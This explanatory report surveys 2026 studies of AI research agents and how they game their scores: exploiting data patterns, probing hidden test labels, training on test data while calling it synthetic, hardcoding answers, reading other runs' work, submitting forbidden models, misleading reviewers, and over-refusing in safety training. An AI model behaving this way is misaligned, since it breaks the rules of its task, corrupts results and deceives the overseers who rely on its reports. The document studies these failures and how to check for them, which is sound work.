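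The agents' score, the performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the way from teacher to ceiling that the student covers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the ceiling is 80%, and a new method brings the student to 75%. Then

$$PGR = \frac{75 - 60}{80 - 60} = 0.75$$

A narrow gap makes this score sensitive to small changes in accuracy. One point of accuracy changes the score by 0.05 here, but would change it by 0.2 if the ceiling were 65%. Wen and colleagues chose two models with a large gap between them, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. Both are small, so a training run took less than two hours.

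The researchers prepared three datasets of binary judgments: which of two chat replies people preferred, whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. The agents searched for methods on the chat data, which was the hardest to game. The researchers kept the math and code data to test whether the methods carried over.

The nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, worked a total of 800 hours to reach their PGR of 0.97. Comparing this with the two researchers' 0.23 somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because the researchers spent far fewer hours and tuned four existing methods instead of inventing new ones. The agents could also submit without limit, which in effect turned the test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is probably due in part to luck.

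Many of the agents' methods were still real solutions to the problem. One, with a PGR of 0.75, compares each weak label with how the student already groups similar examples, then trains only on the half of the data where the two fit best. Wen and colleagues thought most of the ideas were simple and intuitive, but they called this one alien.

### Higher scores without better supervision

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), some agents exploited patterns in the data. In the mathematics set, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so one agent skipped the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. For the coding set, the researchers had collected programs from many language models so that no single model's style would reveal the answers. An agent worked out which programs came from the same model and which models' programs were more often correct.

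Agents also tried many random seeds, kept the model that scored best by chance and used it to train the next one, repeatedly selecting for noise. Some inferred a few of the hidden test labels from how the scoring service's output changed when they altered their predictions. On the coding set, agents wrote tests and ran the programs to check directly which ones worked.

The researchers wanted methods for cases where only a weak supervisor is available. An agent that runs the programs is using a better supervisor, which would be sensible if the aim were just to sort good code from bad. PGR doesn't show the difference because it measures how accurate the student's answers are, regardless of where the accuracy came from.

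None of the researchers had predicted any of this, although they had put substantial effort into closing shortcuts. In the coding set, for example, they had balanced correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty so that an agent could not use it to guess the label. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ways to game it.

Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same tricks. Some tricks don't depend on submissions. For example, an agent that runs programs to find the correct ones needs no feedback from the scoring service.

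Testing on unfamiliar data did not reliably expose the shortcuts either. Each dataset had a second test set from a different source, such as problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and methods that exploited patterns in the data did well there too. A held-out test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on it, and presumably the most common answer is usually right on these problems as well.

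The researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries, so these do not account for the 0.97. However, someone had to look at how the agents got their scores, which was not part of the scoring.

### Transfer to other data

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the best methods from the chat data to mathematics and code, adjusting only the settings. The top method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which Anthropic describes as double the human baseline. These results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had not developed the method on those datasets. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

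The production trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and data on which chat replies people found more helpful. Its half-point gain was within the noise. According to Anthropic's summary, the trial tested the agents' most effective method, but in the researchers' own account it tested a different one, with a PGR of 0.78. That method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, partly from how strongly the student prefers one reply to the other, and trains on corrected labels.

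On the production data, the student's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured those preferences badly, because they only asked the model to pick A or B without reasoning first. Their other explanation, that the method depended on the data and models it was developed on, is also plausible, and one trial of one method isn't enough to tell which is right. A method used in production would also have to meet requirements that PGR doesn't measure, such as running efficiently on the company's hardware.

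### Agents that knew the rules

PGR gives credit for accuracy from any source, so the agents could game it without breaking a stated rule. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) has stated rules and uses an AI judge to enforce them. Each agent receives one of four small base models, which can continue text but have not been trained as assistants. The agent has ten hours on one graphics processor to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks. It may not train on the benchmark's test data, alter the evaluation code or use a different model. If the judge finds a violation, the run gets the base model's original score.

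The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had a weighted average score of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the official versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions. The later conference version of *PostTrainBench* reports 27.9% for the best agent.

Much of this gain may come from putting answers in the right format rather than from greater knowledge or skill. Base models often fail because they get the format wrong, and Rank and colleagues expect that fixing this could take a model most of the way to 30%. Giving the base models a few worked examples and dropping the chat format raised their score to 18.1% without any training.

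The judge flagged five agents a total of 23 times for contaminated training data. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of these flags in 84 runs. Eight of the 12 were on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. Kimi K2.5 committed a different kind of violation. After repeated failures, it gave up on training and submitted the official instruction-tuned model, and it said so in a note in its code.

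Some of the contamination was blatant. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that this was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6 copied test problems into training data that it presented as synthetic, in one case changing only the function names.

Other cases are harder to judge. One benchmark's public dataset has a section labeled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used it without noticing. Claude Opus 4.6 studied which test questions its model got wrong and generated training examples to fix those failures. Researchers do much the same with questions set aside for development, but Claude used the test questions themselves. The scores are unreliable in both cases, whatever the agents intended.

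Agents sometimes broke rules they had recognized earlier. Two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models. After several hours of failed training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the agent's context by then. If so, stating a limit once at the start is not enough for a long run.

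They also suggest that more capable agents violate the rules more, since Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. Their results support this only weakly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no flags, while Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 scored close to the untrained models and still cheated. The judge may also have missed some violations or flagged runs that followed the rules.

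Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Autoresearch* that the PostTrainBench team later re-audited its leaderboard after finding more violations, including agents that had copied the outputs of outside models. But in the paper's own preliminary experiments with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, agents rarely gamed the score when the instructions explicitly forbade it. Those experiments used different tasks from PostTrainBench, so they don't show that newer models are more obedient.

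### Metric fixation

An agent can also follow every rule and produce something useless. Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, applied Karpathy's loop to two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system over twelve weeks. One part gives every book a series of codes that work like the levels of a library catalog. Books with the same first code belong to a broad cluster, and books with the same first two codes belong to a narrower one. The main score was

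$$\text{weighted coherence} = 0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3$$

where each *L* is the average similarity between books in the same cluster at that level.

The easiest way to raise this score is to enlarge the codebook, the set of available codes, because books in smaller clusters are more alike. Suppose the three similarities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, which gives a score of 0.57. If the third level is split into clusters of near-identical books, *L*₃ approaches 1 and the score approaches 0.63, but that level no longer helps anyone browse.

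The agent found that larger codebooks raised coherence while the deeper levels collapsed into clusters of a single book. Chandran and colleagues call this *metric fixation*, where an agent optimizes its metric without checking whether the metric is right or the targets are feasible.

The researchers limited the number of levels and added a third criterion, so the agent now had to achieve coherence, keep genres separate, and maintain a reasonable median cluster size. In 15 runs with more than 150 experiments, it never met all three criteria at once. But coherence, the main score, rose from 0.348 for the hand-tuned version to 0.735, so anyone looking only at that score would have seen a large success.

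Chandran and colleagues concluded that the three criteria inherently conflict, and a human researcher then designed a separate processing step outside the model. That conclusion may be right, but the agent's failed search is limited evidence that the criteria can't all be met. The agent could change only settings and the model's architecture. It also wasted some of its experiments, training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times although its instructions said that this caused overfitting.

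Telling the agent why each metric mattered, reporting several metrics, and having people check the results between runs all reduced the problem. None of these measures led the agent to question the metric. This was partly by design, since the agent had no permission to change the evaluation.

An agent working on the other part of the recommendation system did look beyond its score. It was asked to increase how often six recommended books included the customer's next purchase. While working on something unrelated, it noticed that about 83% of the catalog was missing from the index because those books had no purchase history. It added those books to the index using only their text, which expanded coverage 5.8-fold. Nobody had asked for this, and it did not raise the score. Chandran and colleagues note that the agent could see the gap only because its instructions included statistics about the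 data.

### Precise ends and loose means

These flaws concerned what the agents should achieve. Wen and colleagues found that the agents needed much less precision about how to achieve it. The researchers gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. They still reached almost three times the human baseline, but made much less progress than the agents with separate directions.

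More detailed guidance made the results worse. One version had agents propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick test, and then train in full. This sequence pushed agents into full training before they had checked the assumption behind an idea. Agents without a prescribed sequence ran small experiments first and trained in full only if the assumption held.

Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many were similar, and others sounded principled but didn't work, so the agents spent computing time on ideas they would otherwise have dropped early. Both findings come from development logs, not full-scale comparisons. Ideas from people may not help either. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, found no gain from starting agents on ideas from experienced researchers.

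Amazon's results also support letting agents choose their own methods. On the purchase-prediction task, an agent restricted to changing settings and architecture reached 3.73%, slightly below the hand-tuned 3.79%. An agent that could rewrite the whole training script reached 4.17%. The score rose to 6.90% after the researchers added an agent that repaired code before it ran and another that suggested a new direction when progress stalled. The suggestion that produced the largest gain pointed to how the system represented its input data and left the details open. The stages ran in sequence, so the later ones also benefited from earlier discoveries.

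On PostTrainBench, by contrast, adding structure improved agents' results. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, gave agents explicit workflows for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping records. The average score rose from 23.2 to 26.9 with GPT-5.4 in Codex, and from 12.1 to 19.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in another harness, OpenCode. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several other systems that improved results on this benchmark by adding structure.

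The smaller of those two gains could be partly due to chance, since Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The larger one is harder to explain by chance. In OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained about twice as much as GPT-5.4, which suggests that weaker agents benefit more from structure.

Wen and colleagues also supplied working code for training and for the baseline methods, whereas PostTrainBench agents had to build everything themselves. Much of what Yu and colleagues added prevents routine errors, such as formatting data wrongly or losing track of which model to evaluate. When they removed the instructions for evaluation, the share of evaluation commands that failed rose from 7.6% to 22.8%. An agent can have strict instructions of this kind and still choose its own ideas. But Yu and colleagues also prescribed the order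 of the research steps, which Wen and colleagues found harmful, so the two results partly conflict.

Ends and means are harder to separate when the agent's task is to create a measure. Li and colleagues asked an agent running Muse Spark 1.1 to build benchmarks of valid but hard tasks for other research agents. Three models averaged about 85 out of 100 on the benchmark it built with no guidance. When a person specified in one sentence that the benchmark should test whether authors' rebuttals resolve reviewers' criticisms, the average was 83. When a person wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material, the average fell to 45, and the benchmark passed all five of the AI judges' quality checks. On a second topic, a one-sentence aim helped more, lowering scores by up to 14 points, but detailed guidance again did better.

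Each of these settings had only one run, and the detailed version combined instructions with better sources, so it isn't clear whether the instructions or the sources mattered more. Guidance during the work also helped. When a third benchmark stopped getting harder, a person told the agent to use longer tasks, complete files instead of excerpts, and tests of how the repaired code behaved. Muse Spark scored 64 on the finished benchmark, compared with 88 when the agent continued alone. Those instructions changed the benchmark's methods but not its subject, though they also determined what a high score would mean.

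## Finding and closing the trivial solutions before a run

In the April 2026 weak-to-strong experiment, none of the researchers had predicted how their agents would game the score. A list of shortcuts drawn up in advance is therefore unlikely to be complete, but many shortcuts are easy to find, and finding one before a run is much cheaper than finding it in the results. Five checks cover most of the work:

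1. Ask what the laziest high scorer would do. Imagine an agent that wants a good score and nothing else, and write down its options.
2. Build a few deliberately useless solutions and score them. If one of them beats the starting point, repair the measure.
3. Run a short trial and read the winning code, training data or transcripts as well as the score.
4. Pair each measure with another one that the shortcut would damage.
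5. Keep a test that the agent never sees, and have someone else run it.

### The assistant that never changes its mind

For the chat company, the simplest assistant that scores well is one that never changes its answer. The company can score it without training anything, by writing a short program that repeats the first answer whatever the user says. That program scores better than every real assistant on the share of right answers lost.

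Current models differ in how readily they change their answers. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models factual questions along with an assertion from either the user or a source described as trustworthy. For half the questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the assertion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also followed the trustworthy source much less often (27% versus 98%). Telling models to resist users' suggestions also made them less likely to follow good sources, as Ma and colleagues had found earlier.

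Getting hard questions wrong from the start also improves the score, because those questions drop out of the denominator. They probably account for most of the avoidable losses. In Huang and Zhang's moral vignettes, a user's opposing opinion moved models about 40 percentage points more when the models' own repeated answers to a vignette varied than when they all agreed.

The final test in the company's instructions has this gap because it uses only questions that both the old and new versions answer correctly at first. Suppose the old version gets 3,200 of 4,000 questions right, and the new one would get 75 of those (2.3%) wrong under pressure. If training also makes the new version answer 40 of those 75 wrongly from the start, the test excludes them. The new version then gets only 35 of the remaining 3,160 (1.1%) wrong under pressure, which is within the 1.2% allowance. Its first-answer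 accuracy has fallen by one percentage point, exactly the drop the instructions permit.

The solution is to choose the questions before training, keeping only those the old version answered correctly, and to count a question as lost whenever the new version's final answer is wrong. Including every question would cause the opposite error. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tests how models respond when a student doubts correct work in statics, a branch of engineering. Its raw score includes problems that a model couldn't solve, so it overstates sycophancy in weaker models. On problems they had solved, three open-weight models still rejected the correct work 34.6% of the time.

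A fixed list of questions makes the test stricter, because some first answers change by chance. The company should choose questions that the old version gets right on each of several tries. Some answers may still change, since Huang and Zhang calculate that 21 matching answers are compatible with up to a 13% chance of a different one. Before the run, the company can ask the old version the listed questions again without raising any objections. If it misses 5 in 1,000, the allowance should rise by about that much.

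### Adding a second measure

A stubborn assistant would correct a smaller share of its wrong answers when the user gives a valid reason. The company's success criterion already requires that share to be 90%, so a stubborn assistant would fail at the end. But if the agent's score during the search counts only lost answers, the agent could spend all fifty training runs making the assistant more stubborn. The search score therefore needs to include the share of wrong answers corrected as well.

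Several recent tests of sycophancy separate them. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports how often the model changes its answer in each of four cases, defined by whether its first answer was right and whether the user's opinion was right. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) treats sycophancy and stubbornness as separate failures and gives no credit for replacing one wrong answer with another. The company should adopt that rule, or an assistant that switches answers at random would get credit for corrections.

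The two measures still have to be combined into one number. The table gives the scores of some useless assistants, along with illustrative figures for the company's starting assistant.

| Assistant | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assistant | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Never yields | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always yields | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
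| Yields on a coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Yields to anything that looks like a reason | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The geometric mean, here the square root of the product, is zero if either part is zero. An assistant that never yields therefore scores zero, whereas the arithmetic mean would give it 0.5. The coin flipper still gets 0.5, which would look like progress if the starting assistant were weaker. The company can avoid this by scoring improvement over the starting assistant on each measure, and giving zero overall if either measure fails to improve. The first three useless assistants then all score zero. This rule can also discard a useful first step, because a method that halves the lost answers but leaves corrections unchanged scores zero too.

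No way of averaging the scores detects the last assistant in the table. If every valid objection in the test comes with an explanation and every invalid one is a bare "I think that's wrong", the assistant can tell them apart by whether there is an explanation. The test therefore needs invalid objections with flawed arguments that the assistant could check, such as a calculation with an error in the third line, and valid objections that are short and blunt.

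Then the company should give the agent two or three trial training runs and read the conversations. If the assistant answers every objection with the same polite paragraph, it may have learned a style that the judge scores well. The trial should use the same reply length as the real product, because *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that the trade-off between abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones depends on how much a model can say before it answers.

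After these repairs, the measurement part of the agent's instructions could read:

- The test uses a fixed list of questions that the old version reliably answers correctly, and a second list that it reliably gets wrong.
- On the first list, users object with bare doubt, a wrong answer or a flawed argument. Any wrong final answer counts as lost.
- On the second list, users give a valid reason, sometimes in a few words. Only a right final answer counts as a correction.
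- Your score is the geometric mean of the improvements on the two lists, and it is zero if either list shows no improvement.

The company also keeps a test hidden from the agent, with different subjects and objections written by people. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that existing sycophancy benchmarks each fix the number of turns, the content of the pushback and whether the user names an answer. The hidden test should vary all three, because an agent could fit its methods to anything that stays fixed.

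### Memorized answers in the Quran recitation study

In July 2026, *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* reported what happened before and after researchers closed a shortcut. They asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write a program that takes a speech recognizer's transcript, identifies which verses of the Quran the speaker recited, and splits the text by verse. The program must also reject recordings that aren't recitation. The score is the sum of the errors on these three tasks, so lower is better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.0. Each agent had three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour.

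In the first study, the agents optimized their programs on the same 258 recordings that determined the score. Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. Yet all six runs had found the same general method, and Codex was only moderately ahead when Claude stopped, after 12 or 13 experiments. Codex continued and wrote special cases for individual recordings, including one that matched a particular garbled transcript to its verse. Its three final programs contained 19, 39 and 41 hardcoded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. The instructions didn't prohibit this, and the failure report printed the correct verses after each mistake.

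Scoring a useless solution before the run would have exposed the problem. When the researchers fed the correct answers back into the evaluator, the answers scored about 0.008. A lookup table of those answers would have gotten the same score, although it couldn't handle any new recordings.

For the second study, the researchers held back 107 of the recordings, removed the correct verses from the failure reports, told both agents about the held-out test, and isolated the runs from each other. Codex's programs no longer contained any memorized verse numbers. On the held-out recordings, Codex's errors in detecting and splitting verses averaged 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude, so its general method, without the memorization, transferred better than Claude's. The researchers had expected the opposite. The ranking is tentative because each agent had only three runs. Codex also averaged worse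 on the full score (0.251 versus 0.121) because one of its programs accepted a recording that wasn't recitation. The test contained only two such recordings, so that mistake added 0.5 to the program's score.

The researchers made all four changes together, so we can't attribute the end of the memorization to any one of them. They think the warning probably explains only part of it, since other changes made memorizing useless. Yet they conclude that memorization "vanishes with one paragraph of disclosure". To show that, they would need a comparison in which only the warning differs.

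The paper draws five design rules from these problems:

- Score the final program on data that the loop never touches, and report how much worse it does there.
- Let failure reports show inputs and predictions, but never the correct answers.
- Isolate runs technically, without relying on instructions. One Codex run read a Claude run's unfinished solution through their shared version history.
- Check the agent's own tools for memory that carries over between runs. Claude twice saved notes addressed to "future runs".
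- Report each part of the score separately, and register predictions in advance.

The best program from the second study scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built system it has since replaced in production. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage, because nobody had optimized the older system for this score and the researchers used the held-out results to choose the best program.

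### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) used most of these precautions on a larger scale. In this Anthropic study of ten alignment failures, teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents retrained small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each team worked on one failure for up to 48 hours, and each method it proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. The failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the material a model processes), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

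The score on each benchmark was the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

$$\text{closed fraction} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{optimum} - \text{baseline}}$$

The agents maximized the geometric mean of this fraction across all the benchmarks for a given failure, and a method scored zero if it left any benchmark at or below its baseline.

The sycophancy result shows why the geometric mean matters. The best method's geometric mean was 26.4%. It closed 67.7% of the gap on a benchmark of flattering feedback and 33.3% on one of advice about personal conflicts, so it must have closed less than 10% on the third, which tests whether a user's stated belief changes the model's answer to a factual question. This benchmark is the closest to the chat company's question, and an ordinary average of about 36% would have hidden the weak result.

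The researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before admitting a benchmark. The labels had to be correct, and the responses had to show the target behavior, not just confusion about the task. Benchmarks for the same failure had to differ in domain, data source, scorer or setting, and each had to run in about 30 minutes, on a representative sample if necessary. The researchers also chose models with starting scores between 0.05 and 0.9 to leave room for improvement.

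The benchmark they kept hidden for each failure had to test the same mechanism as the others, but with material from a different domain or new scenarios. A model that lies under pressure, for example, may need a different fix from one that lies because someone instructs it to, so a hidden test of instructed lying would provide little evidence about a fix for lying under pressure. The operating system prevented the agents from reading the hidden data.

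The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then used the hidden scores to choose among the leading methods and applied the chosen ones to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The gains held. The methods also did better in almost every comparison under Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke misbehavior in another. Petri is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark because the researchers had not used it to choose the methods.

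Using several benchmarks appears to have been essential. When one team optimized for a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed the gap by 70.9% on that benchmark, but closed it by only 2.0% on one unseen benchmark and widened it by 11.9% on another. Three more teams each optimized for a single jailbreak benchmark. All three improved on it, but the average change on the tests they hadn't optimized for was close to zero.

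### Refusal, babble and cheating

The simplest way for a model to look safe is to refuse every request. In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of harm at once, scored by Petri. The highest-scoring version reached 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it refused harmless requests too often. The best version they accepted scored 21.6. Of the 73 versions they rejected, 69 failed the check for refusing harmless requests. A model that produces babble also looks harmless, since its replies contain nothing for the judge to flag, so the researchers rejected versions whose replies were too often nearly empty or repetitive.

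In the main experiment, an agent had to describe each method in writing before running it and couldn't revise the description after seeing the result. One monitor approved methods in advance, and a second reviewed the records of all 1,601 methods afterwards, flagging 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance. In others, it had imitated a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one flagged method ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result. The true number of cheating cases may be higher, since the monitoring relied partly on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning.

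### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Anthropic's summary reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the human researchers 20%, but the 20% is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The comparison also isn't direct, because the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, and the agents' result is inflated because it was the best of about 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods,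 and people refine them.

Human ideas didn't help as starting points either. Thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that chose their own direction. Giving each of the five agents in a team a different human idea made the search more varied at first, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. Both kinds of run began with the same review of published research, so the experiment shows only that the agents didn't need a person to pick an idea for them, not that they can do without human ideas.

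### What the checks missed

The capability check compared each trained model with the original on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. It rejected a method only if the 95% interval for one of these scores fell entirely below the original's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, it misses most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

The detailed results don't support the claim in Anthropic's summary that the agents' fixes did not degrade capabilities. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance. A drop of about 10 points would probably be noticeable in a chat product.

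A higher score also didn't always mean a safer model. When tested with Petri, the top-ranked method for deception did no better than one from the middle of the ranking. A method near the bottom did worse than no training, despite a positive score. The researchers checked only four methods for each of two failures, so they can't tell whether the benefit really levels off.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent optimized the Petri score in this trial, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The researchers also did not check whether any of the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

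All of this work depended on already having a way to measure the failures. Some failures are too new or rare to have a benchmark, so the agents would have had nothing to optimize for them. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast which failures the next generation of models will have, and automatically building tests for a new failure from a few examples.

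## Mathematical statements and scores as objectives

Mathematicians have an unusually good evaluator for proofs. In a proof assistant such as Lean, they write a statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects wrong proofs, even persuasive ones. Once Lean accepts a proof, the main remaining question is whether the statement is the one the mathematician intended, which makes mathematics the cleanest test of problem formulation.

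Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, stress that the kernel certifies only this link between a proof and a formal statement. The software around the kernel can also have flaws. A bug in older versions of Lean let one command report success without a checked proof, and at least three proofs that DeepSeek claimed for its prover depended on it. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

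### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects in an online database. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the database listed as open in December 2025. Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and its built-in verifier passed 212 of them as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded these and found 12 ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended, which left 200.

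| Grade | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the question Erdős intended | 50 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |

A perfect check of the reasoning would have rejected the 137 flawed solutions and passed the other 63, but about four in five of those 63 answered the wrong question.

Some of the 50 unintended solutions came from problems that were too easy because they were missing a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own papers. More often, a technical term had several accepted meanings. "Convolution", for instance, can refer to two ways of combining sequences. Bloom's site explains which conventions it follows, but nobody had given Aletheia that explanation. A page of definitions would probably have prevented many of these failures.

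Eight of the 13 solutions that addressed the intended problem were already in the literature. Aletheia solved two of the other five problems completely and three in part. The team's experts thought none of these five results would make a research paper by itself. The slowest part of the project was checking whether a solution was already published and whether it addressed the intended problem.

Erdős-75 was particularly hard to catch. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some of the pairs. Coloring a graph means giving joined points different colors. An independent set is a group of points with no edges between them. The problem is to find a graph that needs ℵ₁ colors (the smallest uncountable infinity), but in which, for any ε > 0 and large enough *n*, every set of *n* points contains an independent set of more than $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ points.

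Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem supplies a graph that needs ℵ₁ colors in total, but whose *n*-point pieces each need at most log₂ log₂ *n* + 3. Points of the same color form an independent set, so the largest independent set in a piece has at least

$$\frac{n}{\log_2 \log_2 n + 3}$$

points. For large *n* this exceeds $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, as required.

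The proof is correct, but outside experts told the team that the listed problem was not the intended one. The site had accurately copied it from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated his own question by omitting part of it. He had stated it properly in two other papers. Feng and colleagues explain the omission for a stronger form of the problem, which also requires the graph to have only ℵ₁ points. Another DeepMind model had answered that form with a much larger graph. Neither Lean nor a comparison with the 1995 paper could have revealed the mistake.

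### Where Erdős-124 went wrong

In November 2025, Aristotle, a system built by the company Harmonic, proved Erdős-124 in Lean by itself. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone to confirm the formal statement before people got excited.

Bloom replied that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem Erdős had posed, but that the problem was an easy one. Erdős had published a harder version in a 1996 paper with three coauthors, and Aristotle's proof seems to have no bearing on it. He published the easier version in two fairly obscure problem collections in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős had meant the harder version and miswritten it. On the other hand, the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that Erdős and his coauthors had overlooked it.

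The formal statement came from Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. The paper about the collection, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), reports a different fault, an unintended extra hypothesis in the Lean code. An extra hypothesis makes a theorem easier to prove because the theorem then covers fewer cases. But Aristotle's proof did not use the extra hypothesis, so it also proves the statement without the hypothesis.

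The two accounts are compatible. The Lean code had a flaw that turned out not to matter, and the easier question was already in the database before anyone wrote the code. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the case as a misformalization that nobody noticed until an AI system found a trivial proof. That description fits Bloom's account poorly because, apart from the unused hypothesis, the code expressed a question that Erdős had published.

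### Types of misformalization

A *misformalization* is a formal statement that does not express what the mathematician meant. *Formal Conjectures* sorts misformalizations into three levels by whether the informal statement was accurate and explicit, accurate but missing detail, or itself not what its author intended. Contributors have repaired 291 misformalizations in the collection.

| Level | Type | Repairs | Example |
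|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | Misplaced parentheses changed the meaning of a limit |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | A definition required all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd, but in Lean these include infinitely many zeros |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | The code left out a hypothesis, which made the statement false |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 | The source meant "for all large enough *N*", but the code covered every *N* |
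| Source | Reporting | 15 | "At most ℵ₀ colors" had become "ℵ₀ colors" in a later paper |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 | The published problem lacked an upper bound |

Translation errors make up 87% of the repairs, while unstated conventions caused most of the trouble in the Aletheia run. The results differ partly because Aletheia had to interpret the prose itself, whereas a person writing Lean code has to choose a meaning for every term. The 87% also counts only errors that people found. A Lean expert can fix a translation error without knowing the field, but recognizing an error in the source takes a specialist, so source errors may be more common among the errors not yet found.

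The one mathematical error, in Erdős-728, shows how easily a trivial solution can hide in a problem. Roughly, the problem asks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n*, with *a* and *b* each larger than some small fraction of *n*, such that

$$a!\,b! \ \text{ divides } \ n!\,(a+b-n)! \quad\text{and}\quad a+b > n + C\log n$$

Setting *a* = *b* = *n* makes both products equal to (*n*!)², and *a* + *b* = 2*n* exceeds *n* + *C* log *n* for large *n*. The repaired version also requires *a* + *b* to be less than *n* + *C*′ log *n* for a slightly larger constant *C*′, which excludes this solution for large *n*.

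Several attempts to formalize Erdős-978 led to a correction of the informal problem. The problem concerns a polynomial *f* of degree *k* with integer coefficients. A number is *m*-power-free if it is not divisible by the *m*th power of any prime.

- **Before:** Is *f*(*n*) (*k* − 2)-power-free for infinitely many *n*?
- **After:** The same question, but only if *k* is greater than 3 and not a power of two, and no prime *p* has a power $p^{k-2}$ that divides every value of *f*.

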